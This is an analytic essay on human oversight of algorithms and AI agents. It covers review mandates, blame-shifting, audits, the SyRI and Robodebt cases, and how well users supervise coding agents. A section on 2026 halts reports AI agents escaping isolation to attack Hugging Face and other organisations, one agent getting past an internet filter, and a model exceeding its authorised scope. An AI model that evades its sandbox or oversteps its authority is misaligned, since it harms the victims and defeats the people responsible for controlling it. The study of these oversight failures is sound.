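Huq accepts that Taylor had information the system lacked, but still rejects a right to a human decision in cases like hers. He argues that people with false stories will appeal too, that a human reviewer cannot easily tell them from honest people, and that wealth or education may be better predictors of who appeals than having a valid case. He cites several studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. The effect of overrides depends on the reviewers, though, and the Allegheny hotline workers did better.

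He adds that a hearing is often pointless because the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count. If a benefit depends on income alone, a sympathetic story won't change the decision. But the recorded facts can be wrong even when the list is fixed. Taylor only needed the housing authority to correct what it had on file.

His last argument is that errors of this kind call for better data, which would help everyone, including those who never appeal. He would give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". But an agency can improve its data and hear appeals at the same time, and a person who loses a home this month cannot wait for the next version of the system. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose combining an individual right to contest AI decisions with rules for whole systems. That right does not require a person to approve every output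 beforehand.

A hearing before someone who cannot change the result loses most of its value, but it may still affect how people behave. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official to obeying the law later, though Huq notes that others have challenged the evidence. If the effect is real, a sham hearing might produce it too, so an agency could get people to comply without listening to them.

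### Cases the rules did not foresee

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends human judgment on the basis of individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can do this. An algorithm that learns from past cases generalises from them by design, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem.

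Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that the patient can receive a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can adjust the estimate. Better software could ask about transfusions, but only if its designers had thought of the question.

Huq replies that people rely on generalisations too, and that designers can give an algorithm any individual facts that are reasonably available. He also points to the drawbacks of discretion. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial gaps.

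Binns raises a similar problem, that officials may apply their judgment unevenly. If a caseworker looks closely at one family's circumstances but not at the next family's, only the first receives individual justice. This is a drawback to weigh against the benefit, but it doesn't refute the argument for human judgment, since a system that gave nobody individual attention would treat people equally but fail everyone whose case was unusual.

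Some people also hope a human will show mercy by giving a lighter outcome than the rules prescribe. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot be the basis of a right. That is a good argument against an individual right, but a legislature could still require a human decision-maker to keep mercy possible.

Discretion is the ability to decide differently, so it cannot survive nominal review at all. The loan officer who reads every file has discretion even if she nearly always agrees with the score, but the Polish clerk lost it when his manager forbade overrides, however well he understands the person in front of him.

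### From reassurance to a doubtful algorithm

Defenders of mandates also want a person who can be held to account. Green's second charge against the 41 policies he surveyed is that they have the opposite effect. His argument runs as follows:

1. Officials or the public worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. Policymakers answer that a person will check its outputs.
3. This reassurance lets an agency adopt an algorithm that it would not trust to decide alone.
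4. The person cannot reliably catch the errors, so the original worry remains.
5. When someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor blame the person.

*State v. Loomis* illustrates the first four steps. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the COMPAS score might be wrong or biased, and that relying on it might violate due process. It ruled that the score could not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community, and required that judges receive a list of concerns about the tool along with the score. Judges were told that COMPAS was reliable enough to use but might be unreliable, and they had no way to tell which was true for a particular defendant. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in an experiment, and Crootof and colleagues report that the warnings had limited effects.

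Green goes further than his evidence when he concludes that the court should have kept COMPAS away from judges until its quality improved. Without the score, judges would still have sentenced people and made errors, and a tool that is not good enough to decide alone may still improve a judge's decisions. The court had no comparison of sentences with and without the score. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety from a similar tool in Virginia, which suggests that the court could not assume an improvement.

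Austria's employment service offered similar reassurance about an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### An arrest in Detroit

The last step is clearest in a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him incorrectly. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its users. In 2021 the police chief told the television programme *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and blamed the arrest on sloppy investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer had already faced discipline.

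According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers who arrested everyone it named would arrest 24 wrong people for each right one. Such a tool might still provide leads if investigators find independent evidence before they act. The detective may well deserve blame for failing to do so. But the department's leaders chose the system despite public opposition, and they were better placed than a detective to learn its error rate and to forbid arrests without independent evidence. The department's data also showed that it used the system almost exclusively on Black suspects, and no detective working on a single case could have corrected that.

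Green thinks only a ban on police facial recognition would be an adequate remedy. That conclusion depends on his view of how the technology affects civil liberties, since a police force could stop blaming the wrong person without giving up the software.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the system.

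One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically. A valve then opened to release pressure but jammed open, and water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

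The operators also had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

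Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the attention on them hid the choices of the people who designed the control room, cut corners on valve tests and ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe. The operators at least controlled the pumps. A reviewer who signs whatever the software proposes has even less influence on the result, and so fits her description better.

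Her concept rests on a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it does not show how often the wrong person gets the blame. Crootof and colleagues add two examples that differ in who was held responsible. After ten sailors died in a collision involving the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the ship's confusing steering system faced any known consequences. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the plane's automated flight controls and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. In Kentucky, if Albright is right, some of the blame may even have moved from the judges to the legislature.

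### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues accuse vendors and commentators of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its drawbacks, much as polluters use green labels. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect, they write, the claim is probably humanwashing.

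This is an excellent question for a sales meeting, but it can mislead as a test, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate algorithm also changes little. The paper is also an argument about language and doesn't count how many such claims are empty.

Its best evidence is the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which would not have covered systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have reduced its exposure to claims by saying a system had a human in the loop, without explaining what that human did.

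### Putting liability on the deployer

A defender of mandates can reply that removing the human reviewer would not by itself make anyone more senior answerable, and institutions outside the loop would remain well protected.

 

*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on AI and liability, explains how contracts that limit liability, together with gaps in the law on negligence and defective products, distance the organisations that create AI products from the harm and make it harder for injured people to recover damages. Even if nobody signs the decision, the vendor can use the contract to limit its liability, and the agency can blame the vendor.

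Michigan's experience partly supports this reply. Many of the MIDAS findings had no reviewer to blame, yet the state did not readily accept responsibility. It agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud only after a class action. It also reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million, so victims could hold the state responsible, but only after years of wrongful charges.

The article proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. A legislature could do so and keep the reviewer, for instance by making the deployer compensate people for wrongful decisions whether or not an employee approved them. An insurer in Cigna's position would then pay for some of the harm from a hasty denial and have a reason to fund longer reviews or better software. The incentive would be weak if few people sought compensation. If one wronged patient in five did, the insurer would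 pay for only a fifth of the harm unless each award were five times as large.

Employers could still discipline the reviewer afterwards, as Detroit's case suggests, so staff would need protection when they had followed instructions or lacked the time to check. With those rules in place, Green's fifth step would largely fail, because a reviewer's signature would no longer help the agency or the vendor escape liability. His third step would remain, since officials could still use the promise of a human check to win approval for a poor algorithm. To address that, Green proposes making agencies justify the algorithm publicly before they adopt it.

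## Reviewing single decisions versus stopping or retraining the system

A public body that can make an agency justify an algorithm can also reject the algorithm. Rejecting, halting, withdrawing and retraining are all forms of authority over the system as a whole. Most of the failures described so far occurred in case-by-case review. They do not show whether people can judge a whole system, which takes different knowledge and is done at a different pace.

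| | Case-by-case review | System-level authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | Whether this output is wrong | Whether the system errs too often, treats a group unfairly or breaks the law |
| When the person can act | Before the decision takes effect, if in the loop | Once evidence has built up, which can take days or years |
| What the person can undo | One output | Future outputs, and past ones only if somebody reopens them |
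| Who usually holds the power | Caseworkers, judges, doctors, officers | Managers, vendors, regulators, courts, legislatures |

Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers, and illustrate them with a hospital example. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. A system designer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and eventually retrains the system. A compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. The radiologist sees too few AI-generated reports to notice drift, and the designer may not be able to read a scan.

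### Errors that appear only in the aggregate

Suppose a benefits agency changes its application form, and the error rate of its scoring tool rises from 5% to 8%. If a caseworker checked 100 files and caught every error, which is unlikely, she would find an average of five before the change and eight after it. But even at the old error rate, about one in eight batches of 100 files would contain eight or more errors, so finding eight would give her little reason to suspect that the tool had become less accurate.

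An auditor instead draws 1,000 decisions at random and establishes the right answer in each. At the old rate about 50 would be wrong, and the auditor finds about 80. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a sample, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.69 percentage points.

The three-point gap is therefore more than four standard errors, and chance alone would produce it less than once in 10,000 audits. This assumes the old rate is known exactly. If it came from an earlier audit of the same size, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is still strong evidence. An audit of only 200 cases would leave real doubt.

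The agency could not learn this from its override log. The weaker reviewer from the earlier calculation, who overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, would override 110 of 1,000 decisions before the change and 116 after it. That increase of six is smaller than the chance variation in the count, which is about ten either way.

The auditor also has an easier job than the reviewer. She can spend an hour on each case and use evidence that arrived after the decision, such as the result of an appeal. Her audit would take 1,000 hours, while spending ten minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would take 50,000.

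Some faults can't be seen in any single decision. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, each rejected woman's file may contain a plausible reason for rejecting her. But with 1,000 applicants of each sex, the gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. An auditor can find the gap without knowing who would have done the job well, but needs a standard of fairness to call it an error.

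An overall error rate can also hide a fault that affects only some claimants. Suppose the whole rise from 5% to 8% comes from self-employed claimants, who make up a tenth of the total. Their error rate has then risen from 5% to 35%, but an auditor will see this only by counting them separately. If a fault affects just 1% of claimants and raises their error rate to 50%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.45%, and an audit of 1,000 would probably miss it. One of those claimants, or a caseworker who knows their circumstances, is likely to notice sooner.

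### What has to be in place for an audit to help

The auditor needs cases where someone can establish the right answer. Courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released, so bail decisions are far harder to audit than benefit payments. Even when the right answer becomes known, it comes late. If a tool makes 500 decisions a day and appeals take 90 days, it will make 45,000 more decisions before the auditor has results from the day the fault began. If the fault raises the error rate from 5% to 8%, about 1,350 of those decisions will be extra errors.

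Halting a tool leaves its past errors in place until someone reopens the cases. An agency can repay money it wrongly took, as Michigan did, but no one can give back a month in jail or undo a missile strike. Waiting to measure an error rate is therefore much less acceptable in those settings.

Someone also needs the power to act on the results, and has to use it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled exams with grades from an algorithm based on schools' past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Teachers tend to predict generously, so the 40% is not an error rate, but the pattern was immediately obvious. After student protests, the government dropped the algorithm's grades four days after the A-level results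 came out.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) mentions a case from Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon criticising the Colombian police. According to its published decision, Meta had put the cartoon in a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed matching posts. Users appealed 215 of those removals, and Meta's reviewers sided with the user in 98% of them. Yet Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software kept removing the cartoon while reviewers corrected individual removals.

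### Justification first, then public approval

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution that adopts the algorithm. An agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first write a report justifying that use, with evidence that staff can perform whatever oversight the agency promises. The agency would then publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

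In its justification, the agency first considers whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green mentions police facial recognition and predictive policing as possible examples. If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion when officials must weigh vague or conflicting aims in circumstances that are hard to classify in advance. To count as trustworthy, regardless of how much staff trust it, the algorithm must make accurate and fair predictions in rigorous tests, and its code, training data and development records must be open. The tests are stricter when the stakes are higher.

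| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

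Green accepts in this grid that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when the rules are clear and the algorithm is good.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together has to test them together. Developers would start with quick, cheap online experiments on members of the public, then study practitioners in a laboratory. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring the algorithm's use afterwards, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities.

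Green models public approval on existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must report publicly on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the City Council's approval. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and must respond to them.

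The proposal would require evidence that a promised human check works, so the promise alone could not win approval for a poor tool. But in the two mixed cells of the grid, people decide alone by default, and no one has to show that they decide well. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm. A city that followed this default would let those judges keep deciding unaided until somebody proved that the tool helped. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm does not oblige an agency to leave things as they are. That is true, but testing current practice by the same standard would be fairer.

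Short experiments also cannot show the boredom and fading skills that set in after months of monitoring. A council approves a tool as it is at the time of the vote, but the tool's error rate may rise afterwards. The council could address this by having each approval expire after two years unless the agency produces a new audit.

### Distrusting the overseers

Laux supports testing but adds that the people who hold system-level authority can fail too. He takes his approach from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through fixed terms of office and independent courts. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and draws six principles from it for overseeing AI:

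- **Justification:** organisations must show evidence that their overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on repeat business from the developers they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, so that one careless or corrupt person cannot decide alone.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single oversight body holds all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check each other.
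- **Justiciability and accountability:** people harmed by poor oversight can appeal or sue.
- **Transparency:** organisations publish how their oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

The principles can conflict. Auditors who have to leave after a few years take their knowledge of the system with them, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill. He also warns that groups can amplify their members' errors, and that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgment. Consistent with this, Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students flying alone.

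Laux presents these effects as anticipated and marks several as highly uncertain. He is more confident about how the measures affect bad incentives than about how they affect lack of skill. They are most useful against a weakness in audits that the arithmetic leaves out, which is that the developer often chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed can find 80 errors in 1,000 cases and report them as within expectations.

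### Suspension and withdrawal under the AI Act

Besides the "stop" button and the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system, the EU's AI Act gives providers and regulators authority over whole systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think a high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Regulators can step in if companies do not. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each member state appoints authorities to enforce the rules for AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 79* page, whose text predates the July 2026 amendments, describes the national procedure. If an authority has sufficient reason to suspect that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it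 evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country. That measure counts as justified unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months.

The 15 days start only after the evaluation, for which the procedure sets no deadline. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it.

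These powers depend on someone monitoring the system. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must suspend a system once it has "reason to consider" that the system poses a risk, but a deployer that never measures the system's errors may never find such a reason. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26. Some wrong decisions, such as those based on predictions of reoffending, take two years to come to light, and the logs may be gone by the time an auditor needs them. Requiring deployers to keep logs longer for such uses would cost little. Because most of the Act's high-risk duties have not started yet, the best evidence of how such powers work comes from elsewhere.

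### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) without learning its error rate. The system combined government records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debt to pick out people for officials to investigate for fraud. Officials did the investigating, so there was a human between the software and any penalty.

Civil-rights groups sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, so the judges could not check it or rule out discrimination. They decided that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

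The law had been in force since 2014, and the lawsuit took almost two years. The state did not appeal, and SyRI never resumed. But in December 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a broader bill on data-sharing partnerships, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

The judges could rule against SyRI without statistics, because the state had to justify the intrusion and could not do so without opening the model to inspection. No caseworker could have reached that result by reviewing flagged households, however carefully. The ruling did not settle whether SyRI was good at finding fraud.

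### Robodebt: years of warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme took much longer to stop, although its fault was simpler. When someone's tax and welfare records did not match and they supplied no payslips, the system spread the annual income in the tax record evenly over 26 fortnights. For someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June, averaging shows A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported none, and so produces a debt.

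An employee who checked that file would have found real tax data and correct arithmetic. The error was in the rule, and anyone with authority over the rule could have found it by working through one example.

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Public complaints surged around the end of 2016. From March 2017 a tribunal began to overturn individual debts based on averaging. The government neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the system. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

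That was nearly three years after the public outcry and about five after the legal advice. The government did not bring back the practice. It refunded or cancelled the debts, and a judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Refunds could not repair all the harm. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

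The tribunal members who overturned debts reviewed individual cases competently. As with Meta's cartoon, each correction helped one person but did not stop the system. The system continued because the government, which controlled it, had reasons not to stop it, having counted the expected debts as savings in its budget.

### Halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have moved faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them.

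METR, a research organisation, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The first public warning came from the victim, but counting the messages between these agents would have revealed the fault without anyone judging individual messages.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

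On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, the Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By 25 September it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any operation in which they use tools. The Associated Press instead links this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

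The second escape came 23 days after the restart, so the August pause had not made OpenAI's training secure. This does not prove that OpenAI had neglected the first fault, because the two incidents involved different barriers. A halt prevents further harm while it lasts, but safety after a restart depends on whether people have found and fixed the cause.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, at an earlier stage. Reuters says in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October. Testers found the fault before any customer had the model, so nobody outside OpenAI needed compensation and no service had to close.

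Anthropic's fault took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the badly configured tests dated back to April and that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It continued to release models, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In early September it disclosed a fourth incident, so either its first disclosure was incomplete or another breach had followed.

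Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves. The companies could act in days or weeks because one management controlled the system and a pause in training takes nothing away from the public. The incidents also had victims who could trace an attack and had the standing to publicise it, unlike a casual worker disputing a debt letter. The companies made every decision to stop without an order from a regulator, so these cases are little evidence of what an unwilling company would do.

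### Why keep both powers

The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. An audit cannot protect the first people a fault harms. For a decision to jail someone or bomb a house, a reviewer with time and independent evidence is very valuable, even if most of the system's faults can be seen only across many decisions.

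Stopping a system can also increase errors, depending on what replaces it. If a tool's error rate has risen to 8% and the staff who would take over are wrong in 12% of cases, switching it off adds 40 errors per 1,000 decisions. The better response is to keep the tool running while developers repair it and to send the affected group of cases to people in the meantime, which requires reviewers who have kept their skills.

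Reviewing individual decisions cannot settle whether an algorithm should exist. Green points out that even perfect reviewers would not fix a system that expands surveillance or violates rights, and that their success would make the system harder to oppose. Managers may also delay stopping a system because they assume reviewers are catching its errors. So an organisation that keeps reviewers still has to audit the final decisions.

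Successful appeals and overrides are also an early warning, if they reach someone who can change the system. An organisation could decide in advance that if, say, half of the appeals against a rule succeed, the rule is suspended until a named official has examined it and published the reasons for restoring it. Under such a policy, Meta would have removed the cartoon from the bank long before the Board heard the case. In Australia, a named official would have had to explain in 2017 why the government was still averaging incomes.

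## How well people oversee today's AI agents

The company that controls an AI system can halt it with one decision, but supervising an AI agent while it works usually falls to the customer. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it might read files, edit code, run commands and report back. Most measurements of how well people supervise agents come from programming, where agents are most common.

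### Many steps and no answer key

Someone who reviews a risk score has one number to compare with one file, but an agent produces far more to check. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Each instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent also produced an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read carefully.

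An agent's wrong command can also delete a folder at once, whereas a wrong risk score does no harm until someone relies on it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of actions taken through its developer interface look irreversible, so people can undo most mistakes if they notice them.

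An agent's work often has no single right answer to check against. Two programs may pass the same tests even though one is much harder to maintain. Detection and false-override rates require each output to be classed as right or wrong, so they suit single commands better than finished projects.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Every objection delays the user's own work. But users know what they asked for, so they are better placed to check the result than a clerk reviewing someone else's loan application.

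### Approving 97% of requests

Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Users may be barely reviewing the requests, or nearly all the commands may be harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, but they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans.

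Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what developers call approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

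The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone working on a live website. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting "auto mode", which replaces most of the requests with an automated check and became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August. Zhu and Cai advise accepting such company reports as evidence of what a company tested, while remembering that no independent group has repeated the tests.

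Asking users to approve an agent's commands might be worthwhile even if they catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users refuse 3% of the harmless ones (roughly Anthropic's overall refusal rate), each refusal takes up a minute, and reading each request takes five seconds. Over 1,000 requests, users spend about 113 minutes and stop 0.136 dangerous commands on average. Asking is then worthwhile if a dangerous command would cause more than about 14 hours of lost work. Wiping a customer database would cause far more than that, but deleting an afternoon's work would not. It therefore makes sense to ask only about the most serious actions, which would also tire users less. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

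### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy covered Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

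Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, or from in the loop to on the loop in the terms used earlier. It concludes that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene, not approving every action. This conclusion is plausible, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in selling an agent that can work unattended. If routine approvals catch as little as the later experiment suggests, users lose little by giving them up.

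However, the interruption rate does not show how many errors users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

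Outside Claude Code, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the actions its models took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. If these figures are right, people are less involved in the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot. The figures have a large margin for error because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic could not see whether customers checked the results later.

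Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help users who are not watching closely, except when the agent is confidently wrong.

### Code review at one company

Programmers traditionally review one another's proposed code changes, called pull requests, before merging them into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

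| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

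The number of unreviewed pull requests grew faster than the percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests before the target, about 39 received a human comment and 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which roughly 65 received a comment and 99 had no human review. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review had grown ninefold.

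*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Here the gap probably widened even though more people were reviewing.

The company's records do not show a jump in faults. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though He and colleagues caution that many defects never lead to a reversal and that a larger volume of work can lower the share. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or ones that AI had introduced. A sudden collapse in quality is therefore unlikely, but a slow decline remains possible. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. Because human review fell while automated review grew,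 the study cannot separate their effects.

The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis. He has since joined Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. The company also did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools, and review may suffer less at firms where output grows more slowly.

### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper argues for a different approach to designing agents and does not report a new experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. Their argument has four steps:

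1. Supervising an agent takes attention, an understanding of what it is doing, and knowledge of the task.
2. Prolonged use of AI weakens all three.
3. People therefore become worse supervisors the longer they supervise.
4. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents learn to produce work that tired people approve, which weakens supervision further.

For the second step, Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's work on automation, newer studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking and fading skills, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

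This is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but weaker evidence that overseeing agents makes them worse at supervising. A developer might take the same shortcuts on the first day. Brain activity while writing an essay is a poor guide to how well someone will later check an agent's code. None of these studies tracks the same people over months of supervising agents to see whether they catch fewer errors by the end. In Anthropic's experiment, testers' refusals fell within a single session. A break might reverse that kind of decline, whereas lost skill takes longer to recover.

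The fourth step is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". The step depends on a company treating approval as a sign of good work. A company could avoid this by comparing a sample of approvals with careful independent reviews.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising them.

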